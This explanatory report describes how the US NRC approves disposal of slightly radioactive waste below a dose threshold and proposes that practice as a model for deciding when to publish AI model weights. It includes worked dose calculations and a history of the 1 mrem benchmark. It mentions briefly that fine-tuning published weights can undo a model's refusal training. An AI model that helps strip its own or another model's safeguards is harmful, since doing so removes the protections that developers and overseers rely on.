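# Release from regulatory control below a risk threshold: the US practice for slightly radioactive material as a model for releasing AI model weights

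## What does it mean to release something from regulatory control?

An authority releases something from regulatory control when it stops supervising it because the remaining risk is too small to justify the effort. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities and materials, lets some slightly radioactive waste go to ordinary landfills if the people most exposed would receive only a very small dose of radiation each year. Artificial intelligence developers now face what looks like a similar decision when they choose whether to publish a trained model's weights, the file that makes it work. Once the weights are published, anyone can run the model and change it. Could the NRC's reasoning about waste also be used to decide when to publish a model's weights?

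Big Rock Point, a small nuclear power plant in Michigan, is an example of the first decision. Its owner, Consumers Energy, was dismantling the plant and in March 2001 asked to send demolition debris with low levels of radioactivity to a state-licensed sanitary landfill about 100 km away. The NRC agreed in May 2002 and the shipments began, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report* on a later request to revise the permission. A licensed radioactive-waste site could also have taken the debris, but such sites are few. According to the NRC's *Low-Level Waste Disposal Under 10 CFR 20.2002*, using another kind of facility often shortens the trip by one to two thousand miles.

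The second decision is about a computer file. The developer can keep it on its own servers and let people use the model remotely, or post it on a public site for anyone to download. Posting it lets researchers and small companies build on work they could not have paid for themselves. It also ends the developer's ability to monitor or stop what people do with the model.

### Dose, and the size of a millirem

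The NRC measures what it permits in dose. Its definition adds two parts: the dose from sources outside the body, and the dose that radioactive material already swallowed or inhaled will go on giving to the organs it reaches. Because organs differ in sensitivity, the second part is a weighted sum:

dose = external dose + Σ (organ weight × dose committed to that organ)

The American unit is the rem, equal to 0.01 sievert, and a millirem (mrem) is a thousandth of that, or 10 microsieverts.

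The NRC's "Below Regulatory Concern" policy statement (Federal Register, 1990) offers some everyday comparisons. A typical round-trip flight from coast to coast gives a passenger about 5 mrem. People in Denver receive 60 to 70 mrem a year more from natural sources than people in Washington, D.C. One millirem a year is about a fifth of the dose from that flight, and moving from Washington to Denver adds more than sixty times as much. The comparisons convey the size of the dose but do not show that it is harmless, and the Commission did not argue that it was.

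The United States has a practice for releasing such material and a customary benchmark, but no general rule setting the limit at 1 mrem a year. The NRC decides case by case under its regulation 10 CFR 20.2002, and typically approves release when the projected dose is below "a few millirem per year". According to the NRC's *10 CFR 20.2002 Process for Alternative Disposals*, neither statute nor regulation defines "very low-level waste". The 1990 statement was an attempt at a general framework. Congress revoked it in 1992, so it has no legal force, but its definitions and reasoning are relevant here.

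The NRC's latest proposals do not set a general threshold for releasing solid material either. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a wide revision of its radiation-protection rules that would drop the long-standing duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", but none of the nine major provisions it lists is such a threshold. A companion proposal on low-level waste covers licensed land disposal and more highly radioactive waste, according to the NRC's *Meeting Summary of the July 14, 2026, Public Meeting* (2026).

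### What a licence controls, and what ends

A licence lets its holder, the licensee, receive, possess, use, transfer and dispose of radioactive material on the regulator's terms. Those terms include dose limits, inspections and penalties, and they apply even to material that nobody plans to move. In 1985, for example, NRC staff concluded that the licensee at the Big Rock Point plant needed approval to leave contaminated soil where it lay. Leaving it in place was itself a disposal, and an existing exemption for low concentrations did not apply, as the NRC's *Contaminated Soil at Big Rock Point* explains.

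Exemption moves material from regulated to unregulated status. Under the Federal Register statement, the full range of oversight, inspection and enforcement would continue up to and including the moment of transfer, after which the NRC's requirements would no longer apply to the material. Regulators therefore have to do their checks before the transfer. Many household smoke detectors, for example, contain a little radioactive material. The NRC requires manufacturers to label these detectors and checks that they do so, but a buyer needs no licence to install one.

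Other laws still apply after the transfer. A landfill that accepts debris from a nuclear plant must follow its own permit under the federal statute on solid and hazardous waste. The NRC grants an exemption from its own licensing requirements when it approves such an offsite disposal. If the licensee instead buries the waste on its own land, the material stays under the licence, and the licensee must deal with it again when decommissioning the site.

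People often use "free release" for two different permissions. Unrestricted release lets material go to any later use, with no further conditions. A steel beam could become scrap, then part of a car. The international term for unrestricted release is "clearance", which an NRC paper on foreign and international standards describes as the total cessation of radiological control. Under those standards, a dose of about 1 mrem a year counts as trivial. Alternative disposal covers only one named destination. Consumers Energy obtained this permission for its debris, so the landfill may bury the concrete, but the approval does not extend to other uses.

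When the waste is going to one landfill, the NRC's reviewers can name the people likely to come near it: a driver, a landfill worker and someone who might live on the site later. Unrestricted release requires them to consider every plausible use of the material by people who may never learn where it came from.

A dose limit alone does not show what a regulator has permitted. World Nuclear News (2007), in *Big Rock Point reactor site derestricted*, reported that the NRC had released about 176 hectares of the plant's land for unrestricted public use. The limit for that land was 25 mrem a year from leftover contamination. This is several times the benchmark for sending debris to a landfill, even though unrestricted use is a much wider permission. Land at a closing plant falls under separate criteria for ending a licence. About 43 more hectares stayed under licence because the used fuel was still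 there.

### Too small to regulate

Lawyers call a matter *de minimis* when it is too minor to warrant legal attention. As the 1990 statement made explicit, a *de minimis* risk can be greater than zero. The Commission assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, but still concluded that further regulation was unwarranted below some level. A practice had to pass a two-part test. The public had to be adequately protected, and the controls had to be either achieving no significant reduction in dose or costing too much in proportion to the risk they removed.

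The Commission deliberately did not consider whether a practice brought society a net benefit, because it held that such value judgments belong to the affected parts of society and not to a regulatory agency. A company with contaminated rubble, for example, did not have to show that running its reactor had benefited society. This question would be harder to leave out for AI, because the usual argument for publishing a model is the good that people will do with it.

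### From a secret model to a public one

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source software, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code.

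Fine-tuning means training a finished model on more data to suit it to a task or language. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes. Fine-tuning can also undo the training that taught a model to refuse dangerous requests, and this is much easier for someone who has the weights.

Hosted access keeps the weights on servers the developer controls. The user sends a request and receives an answer, and the developer can monitor, limit or cut off the traffic. Bengio and colleagues set out a series of steps between complete secrecy and complete openness. The table follows those steps and adds a last column showing what the developer still controls at each one. An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to the model.

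| Level of access | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Control all use |
| Hosted application | Use the model through one app or website | Monitor, limit or stop use |
| API access | Connect the model to other software | Monitor, limit or stop use |
| API access with fine-tuning | Adapt the model without holding its weights | Monitor, limit or stop use and adaptation |
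| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Enforce any licence terms; publish newer versions |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and reuse the training code and data | Enforce the licence terms; publish newer versions |
| Fully open | The same, without restrictions on use | Publish newer versions |

The word "licence" means different things in the two fields. A nuclear licence is permission from a regulator, whose inspectors check compliance, whereas the licence on a downloaded model is a set of terms from the developer, who may be unable to tell whether users follow them.

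The biggest difference between rows in the table comes at the point where the weights become available for download, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. In the rows above that point, the developer can reimpose a restriction it has lifted, such as a limit on who can use the model. Publishing weights therefore corresponds to unrestricted release, and hosted access is closer to material that stays on the licensed site while visitors come to use it. Alternative disposal has no row in the table. Its nearest counterpart would be transferring the weights to one named recipient for one purpose, such as an outside auditor who tests the model before publication.

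The two cases also differ in who gives up control. The NRC already has authority over the concrete when a licensee asks to move it. When a developer publishes model weights, the control that ends is largely its own. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no common industry standard or universal framework for deciding when an advanced model should be open-weight.

The closest thing to a *de minimis* test in the debate over releasing model weights is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A risk threshold would turn that idea into a rule by setting a level of estimated harm below which a developer may publish the weights. A capability threshold, by contrast, is a level of performance on some test, and doesn't specify how much harm would follow.

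No published work appears to have compared the clearance of radioactive material with the release of model weights, so this report draws on two separate literatures to make the comparison. The most closely related papers borrow other parts of nuclear practice. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) refers to how regulators of nuclear and other hazardous industries decide how much risk to accept. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts a method that nuclear engineers use to estimate the likelihood and severity of accidents.

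The decision to send faintly radioactive concrete to a landfill rests on four assumptions. The first is that someone can measure the radioactivity and calculate a dose from it. The second is that the harm to any one person stays small under the conditions the reviewers considered. The third is that an error in the estimate would be tolerable even after the concrete has left the site, and the fourth is that many such shipments together would not add up to a serious dose. A threshold for releasing model weights would need its own justification for each assumption.

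## How does the NRC let slightly radioactive waste go to an ordinary landfill?

A company that wants to send slightly radioactive waste to a landfill applies to the NRC under 10 CFR 20.2002, which covers any disposal method that the NRC's other rules do not authorize. Most applicants propose a landfill, but the NRC has also let licensees put short-lived waste down oil wells and feed a filter residue containing uranium or thorium into a cement kiln. An agency spokesman told RadWaste Monitor that the NRC receives only "a handful" of requests each year.

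The regulation itself is only a few lines long. Under its current text, in the eCFR's *Method for obtaining approval of proposed disposal procedures*, an application must include:

- a description of the waste, with the physical and chemical properties that matter for its risk, and of how the licensee would dispose of it;
- an analysis of the surrounding environment;
- the nature and location of other facilities that the disposal might affect, whether or not they hold a licence;
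- analyses and procedures to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA) and within the NRC's dose limits.

This provision, or a forerunner of it, dates from 1959. Licensees could also bury certain quantities of waste in soil without prior approval until the NRC ended that permission in January 1981. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for Issuing a Guidance Document*, the agency had decided to stop authorizing burials without regard to their location, the concentration of the material, the packaging or whether the licensee had notified it.

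### From application to approval

The legal limit on the dose to a member of the public is 100 mrem a year. For alternative disposal, however, the NRC interprets ALARA to mean that nobody should receive more than "a few millirem per year". The NRC decides most cases by this lower figure, which is not in the regulation.

In 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA, which would leave the dose limits as they are. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reported in July that the agency expected to finish the rule in the coming months. Without ALARA, the NRC would presumably need another reason to hold landfill disposals to a few hundredths of the public dose limit.

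To apply the test, the licensee calculates doses and NRC staff check them. For an offsite disposal, they generally consider three people: the truck driver, who sits near the waste for many hours; a worker at the disposal site, who handles the waste and may breathe in dust; and someone who lives on the site long after it closes, who may drink well water or eat food grown there. A few millirem a year is about 1 percent of the radiation everyone receives from nature, according to the NRC's *Disposals of Very Low-Level Waste Under 10 CFR 20.2002*.

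"A few" millirem (mrem) is not a fixed number. According to the NRC (2022), Westinghouse, which makes nuclear fuel, based one request on a limit of 5 mrem a year for landfill workers. It used that limit to calculate the volumes and concentrations of waste it could send.

NRC staff explain their reasoning in a safety evaluation report. They also write an environmental assessment, a short document on whether the disposal could significantly affect the environment. The state where the waste originates and the state that would receive it can comment before the NRC issues either document, and the agency also consults any affected tribal governments. The NRC considered dropping the environmental assessment for these approvals but abandoned the idea after public comments, according to its *Categorical Exclusions From Environmental Review* (2026).

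When the NRC approves a disposal, it also exempts the landfill from licensing for that waste, because anyone who possesses licensed material needs a licence or an exemption. Under NRC guidance, once material is licensed, "no quantity of that material, however small" falls outside this rule. To do this, the NRC must find that the exemption is lawful, will not endanger life, property or national security, and is otherwise in the public interest. In practice, staff apply the few-millirem test to both the approval and the exemption.

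The form of the approval affects who can challenge it. For licensees other than power reactor owners, the NRC amends the licence, which gives people whose interests are at stake an opportunity for a hearing. Power reactor owners receive a letter instead, and the NRC acknowledged in an older account of the process that a letter gives no opportunity for a hearing.

Until 2009 the NRC had no single procedure for handling these requests. It issued an interim one that year, after companies and others asked for more clarity, and replaced it with final guidance in April 2020. According to the NRC's *Issuance of a Revision to the Guidance Document for Alternative Disposal Requests* (2020), commenters on the draft asked about transport, how far into the future the calculations should run, and the combined effect of several disposals. The final guidance clarified what information staff need and what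 steps they follow, but it did not change the range of material they may release.

In 2020, the NRC also proposed letting certain exempted landfills take very low-level waste without NRC approval of each transfer. It later withdrew the proposal, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *NRC to withdraw proposed interpretation of its low-level radioactive waste regulations*.

### A worked case: the water at Vermont Yankee

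In January 2016 Entergy, the operator of the closed Vermont Yankee nuclear plant, asked to send about 200,000 gallons (757,000 litres) of water to a landfill near Grand View, Idaho. The landfill belongs to US Ecology and takes hazardous chemical waste under a state permit. Tanker trucks would carry the water there, and workers would solidify it with clay before burying it.

The dose calculation starts with the radionuclides, or radioactive forms of elements, in the water. Entergy measured ten, and the NRC's *Safety Evaluation for the Request for 10 CFR 20.2002 Alternate Disposal Approval* lists the concentration the NRC assumed for each. The table gives these concentrations in picocuries per gram, where one picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute.

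| Radionuclide | Assumed concentration (pCi/g) | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tritium | 1,870 | November 2015 sample; all later samples were lower |
| Cobalt-60 | 6.9 | May 2016 sample; an April sample had reached 21.5 |
| Technetium-99 | 3.89 | April 2016 laboratory analysis |
| Caesium-137 | 3 | Higher than any sample |
| Zinc-65 | 1.95 | April 2016 laboratory analysis |
| Five others together | 1.83 | April 2016 laboratory analysis |

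The figures for tritium and caesium probably overstate the dose, because no sample exceeded them. Entergy also assumed that a gram of the solid waste would be as radioactive as a gram of the water, even though the clay would dilute the radioactive material.

Tritium makes up almost all of the radioactivity but adds nothing to the dose from outside the body, because its radiation is too weak to get through the wall of a tank. The truck driver's dose comes mainly from radionuclides such as cobalt-60, which give off penetrating gamma rays. In simplified form, the calculation is:

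driver's yearly dose = dose rate at the driver's seat × hours per trip × trips per year ÷ number of drivers

A computer model gives the dose rate from the concentrations, the shape of the tank and the driver's distance from the water. Entergy assumed 40 trips in a year, shared among eight drivers. Each trip would take 78.36 hours, of which the driver would spend 32 resting in the truck. The NRC's published answer implies a dose rate of about 0.008 mrem an hour for a driver sitting 0.6 metres from the water:

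0.008 mrem/hour × 78.36 hours × 40 trips ÷ 8 drivers ≈ 3.13 mrem a year

Entergy ran the same calculation for a driver 3.3 metres away, as in a truck with a sleeping compartment behind the seats, and got 1.29 mrem. Staff thought this distance was more realistic for driving, although a driver asleep in the compartment would be closer to the tank. They accepted the higher figure as an upper bound.

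The table gives the main results. The last two rows cover what the NRC calls inadvertent intruders, people who dig into the waste later without knowing it is there.

| Person | Projected dose (mrem a year) |
|---|---|
| Long-haul driver, 0.6 m from the water | 3.13 |
| Long-haul driver, 3.3 m from the water | 1.29 |
| Landfill worker who mixes the water with clay | 0.016 |
| Landfill worker who buries the mixture | 0.008 |
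| Member of the public after the landfill closes | 0.084 |
| Someone who later drills a well into the waste | 0.11 |
| Someone who later builds on the site | 0.20 |

The driver's dose is about 200 times that of the worker who mixes the water with clay, and more than 30 times that of a member of the public after closure. In this case, transport carries more radiation risk than burial. The driver's dose is also the easiest to check, because it depends on a few measurable quantities over a single year. The estimates of doses after closure come from US Ecology's own model of the site and have to hold for 1,000 years.

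The weak point in the application was the cobalt concentration. Entergy used its most recent sample, from May 2016, but the concentration a month earlier had been about three times higher. The plant's filters were removing cobalt from the water, so staff expected the level to keep falling, but they did not have enough data to be sure. If all of the driver's dose came from cobalt-60, water at the April level would have raised it to nearly 10 mrem a year, which is probably too high to count as "a few."

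Staff therefore made the approval depend on further measurement. Entergy committed to take a representative sample before each shipment and confirm that the resulting doses would be no higher than those in its application, either by comparing the concentrations directly or by rerunning the dose model. A shipment that failed this check would stay under the plant's licence. Entergy also had to keep the calculations on site for NRC inspectors to examine.

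The states saw drafts of the safety evaluation and the environmental assessment in December 2016. Idaho, which would receive the waste, had no comments. Vermont asked about the dose to the drivers and how Entergy would verify the concentrations and keep solid particles out of the tankers. NRC staff revised or added to the evaluation in response. The NRC approved the disposal in June 2017.

The approval covered only the water Entergy had described. The plant's next operator, NorthStar, had to apply again in May 2020 when it wanted to send more wastewater to the same landfill, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation for the Request for 10 CFR 20.2002 Alternate Disposal Approval* (2021).

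### Checking the licensee's arithmetic

The licensee produces the dose estimates, so the value of the NRC's review depends on how closely staff check them. In 2012 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) asked to send 100,000 cubic feet of soil and debris and 50,000 cubic feet of water from its Humboldt Bay plant in California to the same Idaho landfill. NRC staff repeated the company's main dose calculations for workers and for the public after the landfill's closure. Their results came within 5 to 10 percent of PG&E's, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation by Office of Federal and State Materials and Environmental Management*.

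One of these calculations covered the dust that workers would breathe in while treating the waste. PG&E assumed 0.23 milligrams of dust in each cubic metre of air, and that a worker breathes 1.2 cubic metres an hour. Each of six workers would spend about 5.4 hours a year on the job:

0.23 mg/m³ × 1.2 m³/hour × 5.4 hours ≈ 1.5 mg of dust a year

PG&E multiplied the amount of dust inhaled by the concentration of each radionuclide in it, then by the standard dose per unit of inhaled radioactivity. The result was about 0.016 mrem a year. PG&E did not account for the workers' respirators, so the real dose was probably lower.

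The same review uncovered an error in the spreadsheet that estimated the dose to a later intruder. Staff had missed it when they approved two earlier requests from the plant. The reported doses of 0.134 and 0.147 mrem a year should each have been about 1.5 mrem, roughly ten times higher. Both disposals still met the test, but only because the original estimates were so far below it. Correcting an error of the same size in the Vermont driver's dose would have raised it to more than 30 mrem.

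The intruder dose for PG&E's new request was 3.44 mrem. If someone dug into the waste from all three approvals within one year, they would receive more than 6 mrem in total. NRC staff considered this unlikely and concluded that even then the dose would be within "a few millirem".

### Leaving by survey instead

Many things leave nuclear sites without any such application. Office furniture, tools, pipes, laboratory gloves and ordinary rubbish all pass through areas where they might pick up contamination, though most do not. A licensee must survey them for radiation before they leave. If the survey finds no contamination from licensed work, or in some cases only a small amount on the surface, they can go anywhere, and the NRC does not need to know where they end up. This is called unrestricted release.

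The main guide for these surveys dates from 1974. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set its limits for surface contamination chiefly by what readily available instruments could detect at the time. The NRC (1998) noted that the guide does not cover material with radioactivity spread through it, such as concrete or soil. In some situations the NRC allows such material to be released if a suitable instrument detects no radioactivity above the natural background.

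"Not detectable" therefore means something different from "below a certain dose". Huffert (2001), who worked at the NRC, explained in *Status of NRC Efforts on Regulatory Approaches for Control of Solid Materials* that material may pass a survey with small amounts of radioactivity still in it. Licensees also use different instruments and procedures, he added, so one site might release an object that another would keep. A better detector makes the rule stricter even though the object is no more dangerous. Some radionuclides are also much easier to detect than others. Most handheld meters would miss the tritium in the Vermont water but readily detect cobalt-60.

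A dose criterion avoids this problem because it is based on the effect on people. But applying it requires predicting what people will do with the material, which is hard when the material can go anywhere.

The figure of 1 mrem a year comes up mainly in discussions of unrestricted release. In 2005 NRC staff drafted a rule, *Radiological Criteria for Controlling the Disposition of Solid Materials*, that would have used it as the criterion for sending solid material to landfills and a few other listed uses. The Commission never adopted the rule. The draft also contains the view that unrestricted release at 1 mrem a year would protect the public. The NRC has used the figure as a benchmark for landfill disposals too, writing in its older account of the 20.2002 process that concentrations in approved waste are typically low enough to give no more than 1 mrem a year even "if released for any use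 and without any controls".

That comparison helps explain why the NRC tolerates doses above 1 mrem in individual landfill cases. The Vermont driver's 3.13 mrem came from spending nearly 400 hours a year beside a full tanker, and a member of the public would be unlikely to spend that long near one.

### What still applies at the landfill

Once the waste reaches the landfill, other regulators supervise it instead of the NRC. The Idaho site operates under a state hazardous-waste permit, and federal rules require new landfills of this kind to have liners and a system for collecting any liquid that seeps through. At the time of the Humboldt Bay review, the site treated waste in a building that drew air inwards and filtered it on the way out. Workers spread the waste from enclosed cabs, and the planned cover was more than three metres thick. Most house basements are shallower than that, so NRC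 staff thought a future well-driller was more likely to reach the waste than a builder.

NRC staff relied on these arrangements when they granted the exemption for the Humboldt Bay waste, concluding that disposal in a controlled environment, such as a state-regulated landfill, was in the public interest. Most of the waste in that landfill is hazardous for reasons unrelated to radiation, so the operator and the state would have reason to keep people and groundwater away from it anyway. The sanitary landfill that took Big Rock Point's debris offered less protection because it was built for ordinary rubbish, which is regulated less strictly than hazardous waste.

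These controls also do not remove every danger at the site. East Idaho News' *US officials OK plan to send radioactive waste to Idaho* reports that a chemical reaction at the Idaho facility in 2018 caused a steam explosion that killed one worker and injured three others. Workers there face much greater dangers than the radiation doses of hundredths of a millirem in the NRC's tables, and the few-millirem test was never meant to measure those dangers.

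A licensee that buries the waste on its own site avoids transferring it to a different regulator. The licensee still needs approval under 10 CFR 20.2002, but not an exemption, because it already has a licence to possess the material. The dose calculation is also usually simpler, since the licensee controls who can use the land. About two thirds of the hundred or more requests that the NRC received over roughly three decades were for onsite disposal. This had reversed by the 2000s, and 17 of the 20 requests made in the early 2000s and the years just after were for offsite disposal.

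## Where does the one-millirem figure come from, and what risk does it accept?

One millirem (mrem) a year is a round number that regulators chose because the estimated risk was small, not because radiation becomes safe at that level. The NRC's "Below Regulatory Concern" policy statement (Federal Register, 1990) contains the agency's fullest account of the reasoning. Congress later revoked that policy, but the NRC still converts dose to risk in the same way. By that conversion, someone who receives 1 mrem every year for 70 years has about a 1 in 29,000 extra chance of dying from cancer.

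### From dose to risk

The conversion uses the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. The Commission assumed that each rem of dose adds a 5 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer. Since 1 mrem is a thousandth of a rem:

risk from one year's dose = 0.001 rem × 0.0005 per rem = 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million

risk from 70 years of it = 0.0000005 × 70 = 0.000035, or 3.5 in 100,000

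The Commission published the results for four doses.

| Dose received each year | Added risk of fatal cancer from one year | Added risk from 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mrem | 5 in 100,000 | 3.5 in 1,000 |
| 10 mrem | 5 in 1 million | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| 1 mrem | 5 in 10 million | 3.5 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 mrem | 5 in 100 million | 3.5 in 1 million |

The evidence behind the figure of 5 in 10,000 per rem comes from people who received much larger doses, mainly early radiation workers, medical patients and survivors of the atomic bombs. In 1989 a National Academy of Sciences committee (BEIR V) estimated that a dose of 10 rem, received all at once, would cause fatal cancer in about 8 of every 1,000 people, or 8 in 10,000 per rem. Radiation appears to do less harm when the dose is spread over time, so the Commission used 5 in 10,000 per rem.

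This was a fairly cautious choice. In 1988, a United Nations committee had suggested a larger correction for slow exposure, which gave a risk of 0.7 to 3.5 in 10,000 per rem. With those figures, the lifetime risk from 1 mrem a year would be 0.5 to 2.5 in 100,000.

The estimate is less cautious in other respects. It includes deaths but not nonfatal cancers, and it averages over all ages although children face a higher risk. The Commission acknowledged the risk to children and said it might refuse to exempt products meant mainly for them.

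### Why 10 millirem for some practices and 1 for others

Under the 1990 statement, the average dose to the critical group (the people expected to receive the most) had to be below 10 mrem a year for most exempted practices. The criterion was 1 mrem a year for practices that would spread radioactive material widely, such as selling consumer products or recycling metal.

The stricter figure allowed for people exposed to more than one exempted practice. One person might own several exempted products and also live in a building with recycled steel in its frame. NRC Chairman Carr explained that a handful of practices at up to 10 mrem each could bring someone's total close to 100 mrem a year, the level the Commission wanted nobody to exceed. It would take a hundred practices at 1 mrem each to reach that level.

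Carr thought such an overlap was highly improbable, but the NRC did not know how many exemptions companies would request. It therefore made the 1 mrem criterion interim and planned to revisit it after gaining more experience. Commissioner Curtiss wanted to make it permanent, but neither he nor Carr argued that doses become dangerous somewhere between 1 and 10 mrem.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recognized the same problem in a 2002 study for the NRC. According to the NRC's *Outline Summary of the National Academies Study on Alternatives for Control*, the standard for releasing a site could be a relatively large fraction of the public dose limit, but the standard for material entering commerce would have to be a much smaller fraction because people could encounter that material in several ways.

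Waste sent to a single landfill would probably have come under the 10 mrem criterion, because it stays in one place. The NRC now allows a "few millirem" for such disposals, which is between the two 1990 figures.

The Commission deliberately chose criteria that differ by a factor of ten. It argued that a criterion of 0.7 or 12 mrem would suggest more precision than the dose and risk estimates have. A practice that exceeded the criteria could still qualify for an exemption after a fuller analysis.

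### Background radiation and risks people already accept

The Commission first justified the figure by comparing it with natural radiation. People received about 90 mrem a year from natural sources other than radon in Washington, D.C., and 160 mrem in Denver, according to the Federal Register statement. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground, added about 200 mrem for the average American. One more millirem would raise a typical total of around 300 mrem by a third of one percent.

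The comparison is fair in one respect, because natural radiation and radiation from nuclear waste cause the same kinds of cancer. But under the linear model, natural radiation also carries a risk. At 5 in 10,000 per rem, 300 mrem a year for 70 years gives a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100. The comparison shows that an extra millirem would add little to a person's total risk, but it does not justify making someone bear that extra risk.

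The Commission observed that people apparently ignore radiation when they decide whether to live in Denver or Washington, or in a brick house or a wooden one. It concluded from such examples that the public commonly accepts differences of 5 to 10 mrem. It reasoned that if people make no significant effort to reduce a risk, a comparable risk from an exempted practice should be acceptable.

The argument that people accept extra radiation when they move to Denver is weaker than the comparison with background radiation. Most people who move there probably don't know that their dose will rise, so moving is weak evidence that they accept it. They also choose to go, and they get something in return, such as a job or a view of the mountains. Someone who lives near a landfill may get nothing in return for the waste and have no say in whether it is sent there. According to the NRC summary, opponents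 of the 1990 policy objected that general release standards would take away people's right to decide which risks they face.

### What another millirem of protection is worth

The third justification was that reducing the dose further would cost too much for the risk it removed. The Commission did not assign a dollar value to a millirem when it argued for the criteria, but the NRC now has a figure from which one can be calculated.

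In its 2026 proposal to revise the radiation rules, the NRC gives $5,200, in 2014 dollars, as a reasonable amount to spend to avoid one person-rem. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The NRC gets the figure by multiplying the risk of fatal cancer per rem by the amount people are willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Sparing one person 1 mrem is therefore worth about $5.20.

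The water from Vermont Yankee shows what this means in practice. Each of the eight truck drivers would have received at most 3.13 mrem:

8 drivers × 0.00313 rem × $5,200 per person-rem ≈ $130

By this standard, eliminating the drivers' dose entirely would have been worth at most about $130. Even modest shielding on the trucks would probably have cost more.

For a single landfill shipment, cost is the best of the three justifications, because it addresses what the regulator could do about the dose. It is less convincing when many people receive the dose. If a million people each received 1 mrem a year, avoiding that exposure would be worth $5.2 million a year, which is one reason the 1990 policy also had a criterion for the collective dose to everyone exposed.

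The cost argument also depends on the linear model, because if the Commission had believed that 1 mrem carried no risk, it would have had nothing to weigh against the cost of regulation. The Commission wrote that it "does not assert an absence or threshold of risk" at low doses. It claimed only that, below its criteria, further regulation would cost more than it was worth.

Licensees could stop looking for further dose reductions once a practice met the conditions of its exemption, but the Commission said it did not want to discourage them from continuing voluntarily. Curtiss found this confusing and asked why the Commission would encourage companies to spend more if the criteria showed where spending should stop. Carr replied that it was not the NRC's business to tell companies they could not reduce doses further.

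### One in a million

Other federal agencies had used a much lower figure for some hazards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had guidelines that treated a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as insignificant. The dose that gives this risk is:

0.000001 ÷ (0.0005 per rem × 70 years) ≈ 0.00003 rem, or 0.03 mrem a year

The Commission equated a one-in-a-million risk with a dose of 0.01 to 0.1 mrem a year. A lifetime at 1 mrem a year carries 35 times that risk, and at 10 mrem a year, 350 times.

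However, the EPA's cleanup goals under Superfund, the federal programme for heavily contaminated land, allow lifetime risks from one in a million up to 1 in 10,000. The upper end corresponds to about 3 mrem a year, so the NRC's 1 mrem criterion falls within the range and its 10 mrem criterion exceeds it. The EPA also allowed up to 4 mrem a year from drinking water and 10 mrem from radioactive material released into the air.

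The comparison also depends on how many years the exposure lasts. One year at 1 mrem carries a risk of 0.5 in a million. For the Vermont driver, a single dose of 3.13 mrem carries a risk of about 1.6 in a million, and the same dose every year for 70 years would carry a risk of about 1.1 in 10,000.

Most of the dose from a landfill shipment comes during a short job, at least in the Vermont case, but recycled metal might stay in someone's home for decades. The same yearly dose could therefore mean a much higher lifetime risk for the metal's owner than for the shipment's driver.

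### How 10 microsieverts became the international figure

One millirem (mrem) is 10 microsieverts in the units most other countries use. An early source for the figure is a 1987 report by the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), an advisory body chartered by Congress. According to *NRC Activities for Controlling the Disposition of Solid Materials* (Huffert, 2004), the NCRP first judged an annual risk of 1 in 10 million to be negligible, then equated that risk with a dose of 1 mrem a year.

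That implies a risk of 1 in 10,000 per rem. Three years later, the NRC was using an estimate five times as high, 5 in 10,000 per rem. On that estimate, keeping the risk at 1 in 10 million would have required lowering the dose to 0.2 mrem a year. But the NCRP kept the dose at 1 mrem in a later report and called it the "negligible individual dose".

Other organizations also adopted the 1-mrem figure. A 1999 American standard on clearance used 1 mrem a year but allowed higher doses if a particular case justified them. Huffert reported that by 2004 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations many national regulators follow, also recommended 1 mrem as the level for ending regulatory control. For scrap metal, the NCRP considered "a few" millirem an appropriate criterion but noted the growing consensus on 1 mrem.

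A shared limit makes trade easier. If one country cleared steel at 10 mrem and its neighbour at 1 mrem, the neighbour might refuse steel that was legal in the first country. In 2004, the International Atomic Energy Agency was preparing guidance that could serve as a basis for radioactivity limits in international trade. The NRC considered this while working on its own release rule.

The National Academies' 2002 study supported the figure more cautiously, calling 1 mrem a year a "reasonable starting point" for considering a dose-based standard. It did not recommend a preferred way of controlling the material. NRC staff then planned to analyse criteria of 0.03, 0.1, 1 and 10 mrem.

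### The dispute over low doses

Someone who receives 1 mrem a year for 70 years accumulates 0.07 rem. No direct evidence shows how a dose that small affects people. According to an ICRP passage that the NRC quotes in its proposal, cancer risk among atomic bomb survivors is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, random variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect. Ten rem is more than 140 times the lifetime dose from 1 mrem a year.

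A larger study would not solve the problem. About 20 percent of Americans die of cancer, so we would expect about 20,000 cancer deaths in a group of 100,000. If everyone in the group received 1 mrem a year for life, the linear model predicts 3.5 more deaths. Chance alone would typically change the total by more than 100.

Critics of the model argue that it exaggerates the risk. Cells can repair damaged DNA, and some evidence suggests that they adapt to low doses. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the model, based partly on the theory that a little radiation is good for people. The NRC rejected them in 2021, finding no compelling evidence for that theory. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump called the model flawed and told the agency to reconsider it. Two months later, Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, recommended higher dose limits for workers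 and the public.

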